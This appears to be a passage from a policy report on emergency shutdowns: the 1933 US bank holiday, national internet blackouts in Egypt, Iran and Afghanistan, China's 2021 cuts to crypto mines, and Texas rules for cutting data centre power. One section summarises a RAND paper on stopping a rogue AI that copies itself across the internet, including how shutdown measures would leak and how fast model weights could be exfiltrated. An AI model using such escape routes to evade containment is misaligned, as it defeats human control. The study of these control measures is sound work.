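Later events support the warning that this was a dangerous model. Congress had approved the President's future actions under the provision as well as his past ones, and had set no date for the emergency to end. In August 1933 Roosevelt used his new authority to ban private ownership of gold coins and bullion. Banks in the Federal Reserve System needed the Treasury's permission to do normal business until 1947, when President Truman ended the requirement in *Amending Proclamations March 6 and March 9 1933 and Executive Order*. Later presidents used the same provision to impose sanctions on Cuba, China, North Korea and North Vietnam. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that Roosevelt's emergency was still in force, along with 470 statutes that gave presidents emergency powers.

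Congress responded in 1976 with the National Emergencies Act, which ends a declared emergency after a year unless the President renews it. In 1977 it restricted the 1917 provision to wartime again and passed a separate law for peacetime economic sanctions. The clause approving Roosevelt's actions still appeared in the U.S. Code (2011).

Roosevelt's order probably exceeded his authority under the 1917 Act, but ratification by Congress was a reasonable remedy in an emergency. The lasting damage came from leaving the emergency open-ended, and a fixed expiry date would have prevented that damage. The question of how broadly a government can apply an old statute arose again in June 2026, when the US government used an export law against two AI models.

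### Why the banks obeyed

Many banks wanted the 1933 closure, although most operators lose money in a halt. Closing kept customers from withdrawing a bank's remaining cash, and a bank that stayed open alone would have attracted every frightened customer. Detroit's bankers had pressed Michigan's governor to act, and bankers meeting in Baltimore agreed on a holiday before Maryland's governor declared one.

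The national order also changed less than it appeared to, since every state had already closed its banks or allowed them to limit withdrawals. It mainly replaced a patchwork of state measures, which had gaps, with one rule. Silber notes that at least two banks in New York City stayed open on 4 March despite the state's holiday. Roosevelt's order made closing compulsory, with criminal penalties. It also shut the Reserve Banks, so a bank that defied it would have struggled to obtain more cash. Customers could easily see whether a bank was open.

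The country had more than 18,000 commercial banks, whereas only eight US airlines flew the DC-10 in 1979. Federal examiners inspected most of the 5,938 national banks twice a year, and state officials supervised the state-chartered banks. A halt can therefore reach thousands of operators if each already answers to a supervisor. Supervisors knew where every bank was, but they knew less about its finances. Awalt admitted that federal officials had no reliable information on the condition of many state banks, and that even their records on national banks were out of date after weeks of withdrawals. These gaps made it much harder to decide which banks could reopen, though they did little to hinder the closure itself.

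### Sorting the banks and reopening them

Officials began planning the restart on 4 March, before the national closure began. They divided banks into three classes. Class A banks could meet all demands and open at once, Class B banks needed help first, and Class C banks would either stay shut or have to reorganise. Early on 8 March, Awalt telegraphed the twelve chief national bank examiners for lists of every national bank by class, due by 6 p.m. A colleague worked through the night, marking the banks with coloured pins on a map to check that each region would have some open banks.

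The map showed that too few banks could open. Awalt told the Senate committee that about 2,600 national banks could open without new legislation and about 5,300 with it. The Emergency Banking Act allowed more banks to open by letting the Reserve Banks issue emergency currency against a much wider range of bank assets. A solvent bank whose money was tied up in slow loans could now borrow enough cash to pay its depositors. The government could also buy shares in banks that needed capital, and the Comptroller could appoint a "conservator" to run a weak bank while he decided its future. Awalt and Wyatt had drafted the provisions on conservators and bank shares months earlier, which helps explain how Congress could pass such a complex law in a day.

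*Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents*, a collection of official texts, contains the orders for reopening the banks. Each bank in the Federal Reserve System had to apply through its regional Reserve Bank for a licence, which the Treasury had to approve. State officials decided whether other banks could reopen. Licensed banks in the twelve Reserve Bank cities could open on Monday 13 March, those in about 250 cities with a clearing house (a local body through which banks settle payments) on Tuesday, and the rest from Wednesday. Staggering the dates gave the government time to ship currency to smaller towns.

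The Treasury insisted that each Reserve Bank recommend which banks to license. A Reserve Bank that had vouched for a bank could hardly refuse to lend to it if customers panicked again. The hardest case was Bank of America in California, which had more than $600 million in deposits. In 1932 an examiner had warned that its management and the state of the economy put it in jeopardy. Awalt wanted it open because a newer report did not show it to be insolvent and closing it would have been disastrous for the western states. The head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank objected for about eight hours and gave way at 2 a.m.

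On Sunday evening, 12 March, Roosevelt explained the plan in a radio address. He promised that only sound banks would reopen and that people's money would be safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. He had read the speech to Awalt the day before. When Awalt warned that some unsound banks might reopen in the rush, Roosevelt replied sharply that they would open only sound ones.

Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2025), in *Fighting "Fear Itself"*, count nearly 11,000 commercial banks that were open within five days of the holiday's end. Another 2,200 state banks reopened during March with restrictions. In Massachusetts, for example, customers could at first withdraw only $10, for food, fuel and medicine. Nearly 4,000 banks never reopened or had to reorganise, which left many depositors waiting far longer than a week for their money.

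### Why depositors brought their money back

On 13 March customers queued to deposit money. By the end of the month they had returned $1.18 billion of the $1.78 billion in cash they had withdrawn since early February. When the New York Stock Exchange reopened on 15 March, the Dow rose 15.34%.

Silber attributes this to an unofficial guarantee of all deposits in reopened banks. The new currency let banks pay every depositor if the Reserve Banks were willing to lend. The Reserve Banks feared losses, so on 11 March Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover them. The public did not know of this promise, but newspapers reported bankers' view that the government now guaranteed deposits "not officially but morally". In Silber's account, the speech reassured ordinary savers, and the Act gave financiers a reason to believe the speech.

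The economist Barrie Wigmore disagreed in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?* (1987). He put more weight on international causes and thought the review of the banks was too hasty to inspire much confidence. He and Peter Temin later argued that shares recovered because Roosevelt let the dollar fall. Silber replies that they overlooked the jump in share prices on 15 March, which came before that policy was clear. The cash returning to the banks is better evidence than share prices, which could have risen on other news. It shows that depositors trusted the reopened banks, but not why, because the closure, the Act and the speech all came within a week.

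Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, give more credit to the examiners. Supervisors had identified many troubled banks earlier in the Depression but lacked the power to close them. Keeping some banks shut in March 1933 made it believable that the others were sound.

Bank records suggest that depositors did not believe Roosevelt's assurance that a bank opening later was just as safe as one opening on the first day. *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) compared balance sheets from before and after the bank holiday. Banks that reopened quickly gained more deposits than comparable or even stronger banks that opened a few days or weeks later, and the difference lasted for a decade. If everyone had trusted a full guarantee, the reopening date should have mattered much less. Some customers may have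 used whichever bank opened first, but that would not easily explain so long an effect. The delay hurt individual banks but did not measurably slow the recovery of the places they served.

### Cyprus in 2013 and Greece in 2015

Two later closures show how much the restart depended on a supply of cash. Cyprus shut its banks for nearly two weeks in March 2013 while it negotiated an international rescue, which imposed heavy losses on large depositors. Greece shut its banks for three weeks from 29 June 2015, after the European Central Bank refused to increase its emergency lending to them. Both countries used the euro and could not issue more of it on their own authority, whereas the United States had issued more dollars. They therefore reopened their banks with strict limits on withdrawals and on transfers abroad. Cyprus lifted its last controls after two years, and Greece after four.

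## National internet shutdowns

Governments shut down national internet access far more often than they close a country's banks. Doing so may require reaching only a few companies, rather than the thousands of banks involved in the American closure of 1933. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) reviews deliberate disruptions in 61 countries and finds that 83% of the nationwide ones lasted a day or less.

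### How a country goes offline

The internet joins many separate networks, each run by a provider, a university or a large company. Each network holds blocks of numerical addresses, called prefixes. Networks follow a shared set of rules, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), under which a network's routers announce to its neighbours which prefixes they can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. Someone in Paris can open a website in Cairo only if a chain of these announcements leads there and the equipment along the way forwards the data.

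The bluntest way to break the connection is to withdraw the routes. Engineers at each provider delete its route announcements, and within minutes the rest of the world has no path to the provider's customers. No other method is as fast where there are few providers, but this one also cuts off any ministry, bank or hospital that uses them.

A government can instead leave the announcements in place and discard the data at the border. This requires nearly all foreign traffic to pass through a gateway. The gateway's operator can let chosen users and services through, and domestic traffic can continue, so state services can keep running.

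Governments can also order mobile operators to switch off data or all service, in one district or nationwide. In countries where most people go online by phone, this cuts off most of the public but leaves offices and banks connected through fixed lines.

### Egypt, January 2011

*Egypt Unplugs Internet, Wireless Networks* (Corbin, 2011) reports that the Egyptian authorities told internet providers to cut off service late on 27 January 2011, before a day of planned mass protests, and gave mobile operators a similar directive. A 2003 telecommunications law already let the state take control of any operator's network on national security grounds, and operators needed a state licence to do business. Vodafone said publicly that it was obliged to comply.

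*Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011), written that night for the monitoring firm Renesys, reported that most of the country depended on four large providers. Their routes started to disappear shortly after midnight in Cairo. According to a later measurement study, summarised by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, about 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 visible prefixes vanished within 20 minutes, and only 176 (6%) were left after 78 minutes. The providers dropped out one after another, as one would expect if officials were telephoning them in turn. Barnes plotted the routes network by network and saw two main waves of disappearances.

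One provider, Noor, stayed online at first. Schneider reports in *Egypt has left the internet* that Noor supplied one of the Egyptian stock exchange's four connections, which may be why officials spared it. The exemption lasted until 31 January, when Eubanks told other network engineers in *Connectivity status for Egypt* (2011) that Noor's routes had gone and that the exchange's website appeared to be down. Landlines still worked, so some Egyptians used old modems to dial providers abroad. The cables that carry traffic between Europe and Asia through Egypt also kept working, which spared other countries.

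Restarting the networks was even easier than stopping them. On the morning of 2 February, more than 2,500 prefixes returned in 27 minutes. The networks needed no inspection or repair first, unlike the airports in September 2001 or the banks in 1933.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, based on $18 million a day for five days. The estimate covered only the revenue lost by telephone and internet companies, not losses in tourism, online trade and call centres, so the true cost was higher. The shutdown also failed politically, as huge crowds still came out on 28 January and President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

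### Iran moves the switch to the border

Iran's first nationwide shutdown began on the evening of 16 November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, and lasted until the morning of 21 November. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by IODA, an outage-monitoring team at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports that providers disconnected at different times and by different methods. After twelve hours, about 7% of normal connectivity remained. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iranian prefixes announced globally fell from 85% to 55%. Since the blackout was nearly complete, blocking must account for the rest of the lost connectivity. Most Iranians could still use the National Information Network, a domestic network that the state built to work without the global internet.

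When protests followed Mahsa Amini's death in custody in September 2022, Iran's government chose a cheaper measure than a full shutdown. It switched off mobile networks at night for about two weeks, roughly 100 hours in all, but left fixed lines on.

By June 2025, most of Iran's foreign internet traffic passed through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. A research institute runs a second gateway, mainly for universities. During the war with Israel that month, the authorities filtered traffic at the national gateway but left the routes in place. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that international traffic fell by about 90% while selected domestic services kept working. The government said it was deterring Israeli cyberattacks. Many people kept some access through virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry traffic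 through an encrypted tunnel to a server abroad.

The shutdown of 8 January 2026, again during mass protests, was much harsher. Traffic began to fall at 8 p.m. and was close to zero by 10:15 p.m. *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (Prakash, 2026) estimates that it left 92 million people without internet access and with limited telephone service. This time the domestic network also went down, as did the SIM cards of people whom the state normally exempts. An Iranian monitoring project cited by IODA thought the authorities had acted in a rush. A gateway that can exempt state services will do so only if someone has prepared the list of exemptions and applies it correctly.

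A little internet traffic returned briefly on 21 and 25 January, and more returned from 27 January. Even then, traffic was at about a quarter of its earlier level, according to Aceto and colleagues, because the state now allowed only approved services. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes two tiers of permitted access. In a trial at Tehran's chamber of commerce, business people had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed address for their connection and sign a pledge not to misuse it.

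A month later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the Iranian government cut the country off again. Cloudflare (2026), which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw Iranian traffic drop at 10:30 a.m. on 28 February to well under 1% of its earlier level. It stayed there for 87 days, until 26 May. The return was also partial, with traffic on the first day peaking at 40% of the year's highest level and 92% of web requests coming from Tehran.

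### Who stayed online, and what it cost

Some Iranians stayed online with permission. IPinfo (2026), which maps internet addresses, reports that a state scheme gave access to holders of commercial cards, registered freelancers, academics and some industries. By the 59th day, IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) described this tiered access as the new normal. Exemptions make a long halt bearable for the government, but they also leave working connections that people can share or sell.

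Others found ways to connect without permission. Since 2022, activists have smuggled about 50,000 terminals for the satellite internet service Starlink into Iran. In January 2026 the government jammed the signal, and the terminals lost up to 80% of their data in some places but worked almost normally in others. Few people use them because they are illegal, expensive and easy to spot on a roof. People near a border can sometimes use a neighbouring country's mobile network with a foreign SIM card. An app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth gained 72,000 downloads in three days, but it cannot reach the wider internet by itself.

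In September 2026, an Iranian deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut the country's electricity in a crisis because cutting the internet would no longer work (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*).

Leakage may also grow as a shutdown continues. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin use rose from about 20% of its usual level at the start of the second shutdown to more than 75% by the end. The data do not show who was trading, and exempted users could account for much of the activity.

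Analysts usually estimate the cost of a national shutdown by multiplying a day's economic output by the share they think depends on the internet, and then by the number of days. Iran's economy produces very roughly $1 billion a day. If 4% of that depended on the internet, the shutdown would cost $40 million a day, or about $3.5 billion over 87 days. The 4% is only an assumption, and doubling it would double the estimate. The method also counts postponed sales as losses but leaves out the damage from firms that never reopen, which matters more the longer a shutdown lasts.

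### Afghanistan, autumn 2025

The Taliban used a cruder method when they began cutting fibre-optic internet in northern provinces in mid-September 2025, saying that it encouraged immorality. Over several hours on 29 September, connectivity across the whole country fell to about 1% of normal. The mobile networks relied on the same fibre, so most telephone calls failed too. Airlines cancelled flights at Kabul, banks could not process payments, and United Nations staff switched to radios and a few satellite links.

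Service returned on 1 October, after about 48 hours. Afghanistan had no domestic network like Iran's to keep the state running, so the shutdown also hampered the government that imposed it. That probably helps explain why the shutdown ended so soon, whereas Iran could sustain its own for 87 days.

### Fewer companies, faster shutdowns

The cases suggest that speed depends on both the number of companies that must act and what they have to do.

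| Shutdown | Who had to act | Time to a near-total cut | What still got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January 2011 | Four large providers and some small ones | Under 80 minutes | 6% of prefixes |
| Iran, November 2019 | Many providers and the state gateway | About a day | About 5% of normal connectivity |
| Afghanistan, September 2025 | Operators sharing one fibre network | Several hours | About 1% of normal connectivity |
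| Iran, January 2026 | Mainly the state gateway | 2¼ hours | About 3% of networks answered test signals |

Iran needed about a day when its providers acted separately, and little more than two hours once most of the blocking happened at the gateway. Yet Egypt was faster, even with several providers. Deleting routes takes a few commands, whereas blocking traffic at a gateway may require reconfiguring many connections one by one. The number of companies at the border therefore seems to determine whether a government can finish within hours, and the method determines how many hours it takes. Four cases are too few to separate these effects properly.

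In 2012 Renesys counted the companies that linked each country to foreign networks. It judged 61 countries to be at severe risk of disconnection because they had only one or two such companies. It rated 32 countries, including the United States, as highly resistant because they had more than 40.

### Watching from outside

Anyone abroad can check whether a country is offline, without its government's help. IODA does this with three measurements. It compares public records of route announcements every five minutes. It sends test signals to about 4.2 million blocks of addresses at least once every ten minutes and counts how many answer. It also counts, every minute, the sources of stray traffic arriving at unused addresses, since a country that is offline produces none.

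These methods show a shutdown almost as it happens. In 2011 RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, published *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January* alongside a live public display of Egypt's missing routes. Kentik published *Iran Goes Dark as Government Cuts Itself Off from Internet* (2026) little more than an hour after the January cut was complete. Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (2026) shows a warning sign more than four hours before ordinary traffic fell, when 98.5% of Iran's addresses under IPv6, the newer numbering system, disappeared. Few users would have noticed, because IPv6 carried less than 1% of traffic into the country.

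However, each measurement can mislead if used alone. Throughout Iran's 2026 shutdowns, more than 80% of its prefixes remained announced, so an observer who watched only the routes would have thought the country's internet was working normally. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka also used a commercial service that scans the internet for devices. The number of devices it could see in Iran fell from about 935,000 to between 10,000 and 11,000, but after each shutdown it jumped to more than three million. When the researchers sent their own test messages, they got identical replies even from addresses that cannot belong to any device, because equipment at Iran's gateway was generating the replies. These false replies had also made Iran appear to be slowly reconnecting in April and May, when almost nothing had changed.

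Some networks that appeared to stay online had never been subject to the shutdown either. Several networks that the scans placed in Iran received their traffic through other countries. ArvanCloud, an Iranian hosting company, received about 98% of its traffic that way.

National totals also hide local outages. From late December 2025, Iranians reported outages in particular cities and protest areas that barely registered in countrywide data. Outside measurement is therefore good evidence that a total halt is holding, but much weaker evidence about a selective one.

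### How common shutdowns are, and the case against them

The campaign group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, a record at the time. The Internet Society, which uses a narrower count, recorded 59 shutdowns during school or university exams in 2025, down from 85 in 2024 but up from 17 in 2019. Algeria, India, Iraq and Syria order these to stop cheating. India has had the most shutdowns of any country since 2019, nearly all of them regional. One, in Jammu and Kashmir, lasted more than 550 days.

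Internet shutdowns during exams show how routine a halt can become once it is easy for the government to order. They are also a poor remedy for cheating, because students can still cheat by telephone with a hidden earpiece, while everyone else loses access to payments, work and public services.

In 2016, the UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruption of online access and called on states to stop it where it violates international law. The gravest objection is that shutdowns can conceal violence. According to Amnesty International, Iran's 2019 blackout created a "web of impunity" by hiding abuses. Prakash reports similar fears that the death toll in January 2026 was far higher than some estimates. Shutdowns also leave people unable to call for help or find relatives when they most need to.

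A real emergency, such as a cyberattack, would justify a shutdown that is narrow, has a published reason and has an end date, but few of the national shutdowns described here met all three conditions. India's Supreme Court took this approach in January 2020, when it ruled that the government must publish its shutdown orders and may not suspend the internet indefinitely. Such rules make it harder to extend a halt for months, though they need not slow its first hour.

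### The American powers

The US government has a procedure for shutting down mobile service in one narrow emergency, when someone might use a mobile phone to set off a bomb. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities turned off mobile service in four New York road tunnels without warning the phone companies or the public. The confusion led officials to adopt Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) in 2006.

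Under SOP 303, a state's homeland security adviser or the federal Department of Homeland Security can request a service shutdown covering anything from a single tunnel to a whole metropolitan area. The National Coordinating Center, a federal office, asks a set of questions to check that the request is genuine and necessary, then contacts the phone companies. It also tells them when to restore service. A single office passes on the order, as the FAA's Command Center did in 2001.

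The questions remain secret. A privacy group sued for the full text, but in 2015 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government could withhold most of it because publication might endanger lives. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how demanding the check is. Local bodies may also act without this check. In August 2011 the San Francisco area's rail operator, BART, switched off mobile service in some of its stations to disrupt a protest, using equipment it controlled.

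Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 grants a much broader power. Once the President proclaims a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, he may close radio stations and other transmitting devices. To close facilities for "wire communication", he must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. The wire provision dates from 1942, when it applied to telephones and telegraphs. Its wording could plausibly cover internet cables and the equipment that runs them, but no court has ruled on this, so a president who used it would be stretching an old statute much as Roosevelt did in 1933.

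In 2010 Senator Joe Lieberman and two colleagues proposed a more specific law, which would have let the President declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of critical networks to take protective measures for 30 days at a time. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch". The sponsors answered that section 706 already gave the President a cruder power, which their bill would limit. Lieberman weakened that defence by saying on television that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that America needed the same ability.

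Then Egypt went offline, which made Lieberman's idea a political liability. *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011), a note on the technology site LWN, had predicted that politicians would see the event as support for the idea. The senators put "Internet Freedom" in the title of their next version and added a clause denying anyone the power to shut the internet down. Congress passed neither bill and left section 706 unchanged.

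### Why the whole internet is harder

A government can shut down its country's internet because it controls the companies that carry traffic across the border. No government has that control worldwide. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines whether the United States could shut down the global internet alone and at short notice to stop an AI system that was copying itself between computers around the world. He considers three methods.

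One way to shut down the global internet would be to apply Egypt's method worldwide. A small group of very large companies, known as Tier 1 providers, forms the core of the internet. If they all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many are probably based outside the United States, and no official list of them exists. Other operators' monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it. Coercing only the American providers might cut the United States off from everyone else, which would not stop an AI system already running abroad.

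The United States has more influence over the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But these servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other computers store the results of recent lookups. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. Software that had saved the numerical addresses would not need the names.

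The remaining option is to disconnect the equipment. Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but some would continue over satellites and large companies' private links. Vermeer judges a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time, because thousands of people would have to act at hundreds of sites.

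He concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet. Part of his argument assumes that the system would be clever enough to find new routes, which nobody can test in advance. But controlling so many foreign companies would be difficult even if that assumption were wrong.

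Iran's experience supports his doubts. Even with a single main gateway and months of practice, the state left around 1% of devices visible and could not block every satellite terminal. That is enough for a government trying to break up protests, because most people cannot organise online, but it may not stop software, which needs only one working link. At 100 megabits per second, which a satellite terminal can reach, copying a one-terabyte file of model weights would take about 22 hours.

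## Cutting electricity to cryptocurrency mines and data centres

A government that cannot reach a computer through its network may still be able to cut off its electricity. China did this to much of its cryptocurrency mining industry in June 2021, which is the closest precedent for halting AI computing. A mine is a warehouse of specialised chips that run day and night, and it uses so much power that its electricity supplier will almost certainly notice it. Texas has since authorised its grid operator to cut off new data centres, but only to prevent wider blackouts.

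### How the blockchain reveals miners' output

Miners of Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, compete to add batches of payments, called blocks, to a shared public record, the blockchain. The winner receives new coins. To win, a miner's chips run the block's data through a formula that produces a random-looking number, called a hash. They alter the data slightly and try again until a hash falls below a target. This can only be done by trial and error, so a miner's chance of winning depends on how many hashes its chips can compute each second. The total for all miners worldwide is called the hash rate and is usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion hashes per second.

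Anyone can estimate the hash rate from the blockchain. The Bitcoin software sets a difficulty *D*, and finding a block takes *D* × 2³² attempts on average. If blocks arrive every *t* seconds, the hash rate is roughly *D* × 2³² / *t*. The software readjusts *D* about every two weeks to bring *t* back to ten minutes. If half the world's mining machines stopped between adjustments, the average gap would double to 20 minutes. Estimates over short periods are less reliable because miners normally find about 144 blocks a day, and chance alone typically changes that number by about 12, or 8%. A large halt is therefore detectable within a day, but a small one takes a week or more to detect.

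Researchers at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance use data from mining pools to estimate where mining machines are, because the blockchain does not show their location. Mining pools are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. Rauchs (2021), who led the work, reports that four pools with about 37% of the world's hash rate supplied data on their members' locations. The data are monthly and start in September 2019 (Neumueller 2022). To estimate each country's share, the researchers assume that members of the other pools are spread around the world in a similar pattern.

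### Sichuan's weekend deadline

In May 2021 China's State Council, the national cabinet, called cryptocurrency mining a financial risk that needed closer monitoring, according to CoinGeek's *China digital currency mining crackdown continues*. Provincial governments then acted one after another. Miners in Sichuan expected to escape the measures already under way in Qinghai, Xinjiang and Yunnan because their machines ran on the province's plentiful hydropower, according to the technology blog DSHR (2021).

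Sichuan's officials prepared before ordering the shutdown. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* reports that earlier in June the provincial energy bureau asked state-owned power companies how many mines they supplied and how closing them would affect the local hydropower economy. On Friday 18 June, the authorities ordered the companies to cut off 26 listed mines by Sunday 20 June. The mines were in 15 counties, according to CoinDesk's *Sichuan Becomes Latest Chinese Province to Order Bitcoin Miner Shutdown*.

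The order went to the mines' electricity suppliers, so it did not depend on the miners' co-operation. South China Morning Post's *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies* describes a notice telling the Sichuan branch of the State Grid to close the 26 sites. Provincial planners would track electricity use and report on it daily. Suppliers also had to check their other customers, immediately cut off any they found to be mining, and report the results by 25 June. Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) reports that the notice demanded a "dragnet-style investigation" by local governments, and quotes a former miner as saying they had "closed everything".

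News of the order spread before officials confirmed it. Caixin Global's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reports that on the Friday the energy bureau said it was still checking whether the circulating documents were genuine, while industry sources already said they were.

The effect showed in public data almost immediately. By Saturday morning, three of the five largest mining pools had lost between 10% and 22% of their hash rate, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the world total at a low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June. The centre's figures for the United States imply a world average of about 149 EH/s in January, so the fall was more than 60%. A single day's low probably exaggerates the drop, and other provinces' measures contributed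 to it. Even so, China had clearly shut down much of a worldwide industry within weeks.

The order worked best against miners who had co-operated with the government. The 26 listed mines had registered with the authorities and set up in approved industrial zones. The Block expected the crackdown to be less effective against smaller mines that bought power privately from small hydroelectric plants outside the State Grid. Registration made a mine easier to close, which gave other miners a reason to stay off official lists.

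### Where the machines went

Cambridge's estimates show how far mining shifted between countries.

| Share of world hash rate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% (reported) | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China's share had been falling well before the ban, and its miners were used to moving. Many took their machines to Sichuan in the rainy season for cheap hydropower and back to Xinjiang in the dry season for coal power. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%. A mining machine needs little besides electricity and a modest internet connection, so a miner can restart it almost anywhere with both.

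China's order also set no conditions for restarting, so miners could resume legally only by leaving the country, whereas an airline with grounded aircraft can repair them and wait. By 21 December the world hash rate had nearly regained its level before the ban, at 193.64 EH/s, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11 EH/s. Some of this growth came from new machines, since American mining had been expanding quickly before China acted. The halt largely succeeded in removing mining from China's legal economy, but it reduced mining worldwide for only about six months. Research by de Vries and colleagues, cited by Cambridge, suggests that it may also have made the industry dirtier.

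Mining also continued in China itself. China's reported hash rate was effectively zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30.47 EH/s in September, more than a fifth of the world total. Cambridge doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in a month. It thought many had kept running throughout and hidden their location with VPNs or other foreign proxy servers. A distant proxy slows the connection, which costs a miner money, so miners had reason to switch to Chinese proxies once they felt safe. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* gives the same explanation. The covert miners often used off-grid electricity and spread their machines over many small sites.

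Disguised locations distort the estimates for other countries too. Cambridge's data put 3.06% of world mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either. They thought the problem was usually moderate and became serious only after a sudden shock such as a ban. This is a grave weakness when the data are used to measure compliance, because officials most need accurate figures just after ordering a halt. Miners can easily fake their location, but they cannot fake the world hash rate, which is calculated from work that anyone can check. The fall in the world total is therefore good evidence that many Chinese machines stopped, but the reported zero for China was almost certainly wrong.

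Cambridge estimates from pool data that about a fifth of the world's mining was in China in January 2022, seven months after a ban that state-owned power companies enforced. Its country estimates end that month, so they cannot show how much covert mining China had in 2025 or 2026.

### Kazakhstan cuts off the newcomers

Many miners leaving China went to neighbouring Kazakhstan, where electricity was cheap. The country's hash rate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power outages followed, and in early January 2022 a week-long national internet shutdown forced miners to stop again. Later that month the grid operator cut off the mines' electricity to save power for other customers. The government also raised taxes on mining and began pursuing unregistered mines.

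Cambridge estimates that Kazakhstan averaged 24.79 EH/s in January, only 9% below the October peak. A monthly average cannot show how completely the mines stopped during a stoppage of a few days. Unlike China, which wanted to eliminate the industry, Kazakhstan acted because it was short of electricity, which is also why American grid operators may disconnect large users.

### Texas and the 75-megawatt threshold

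The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. When supply runs dangerously short, it orders utilities to carry out "firm load shed", cutting off customers who normally have a right to uninterrupted power. Utility Dive reported that Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires data centres and other large users to accept cuts during such an event. The enrolled text, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), and the state's later rules create four arrangements.

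| Arrangement | Users covered | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cut-off | Users connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025 | When utilities are carrying out firm load shed |
| Order to run backup generators or reduce demand | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts (MW) whose backup can meet at least half their demand | After ERCOT has used nearly all its market reserves |
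| Paid reductions | Volunteers with demand of at least 75 MW | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |
| Full, unpaid cut within 30 minutes | New sites above 75 MW that share a grid connection with an existing power plant | On an emergency instruction from ERCOT |

The clause on compulsory cut-offs has no minimum size, although news reports often treat 75 MW as the threshold for the whole law. It exempts certain critical industrial users and natural gas facilities, as well as every data centre connected before 2026. The utility must install any switching equipment it needs before connecting a customer covered by the clause, so both the legal authority and the means to disconnect that customer should be in place before an emergency.

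The Public Utility Commission of Texas has since set detailed rules for data centres that share a connection with a power plant, in *16 TAC §25.205*, and in September 2026 it adopted standards for connecting other large users. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee from its March draft and gave developers more time to meet deadlines. Senate Bill 6 requires a duty to disclose backup generators and a power to order their use, and the March draft included both, according to Blumrosen in *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

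The first dispute under the 30-minute rule concerned an AI data centre. *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm White & Case, describes the planned 260 MW site, which Crusoe will develop with Google and which will share a grid connection with a wind farm in northern Texas. Crusoe argued that shutting down in 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. In July 2026 the commission replied that developers accept this risk in exchange for a faster connection. It asked ERCOT to give an hour's warning where practicable, but kept the 30-minute limit.

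The developers also objected that a neighbouring data centre already had to give up 265.5 MW, the wind farm's full capacity, and that the new site would raise the total to 525.5 MW. ERCOT answered that a lower figure would let developers attach a huge data centre to a token generator and keep most of its demand outside the grid operator's control. The commission agreed, and its conditions will bind any future owner of the site. An AI data centre in Texas can therefore be legally required to stop drawing grid power within half an hour, without compensation.

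### Who has authority over data centres elsewhere

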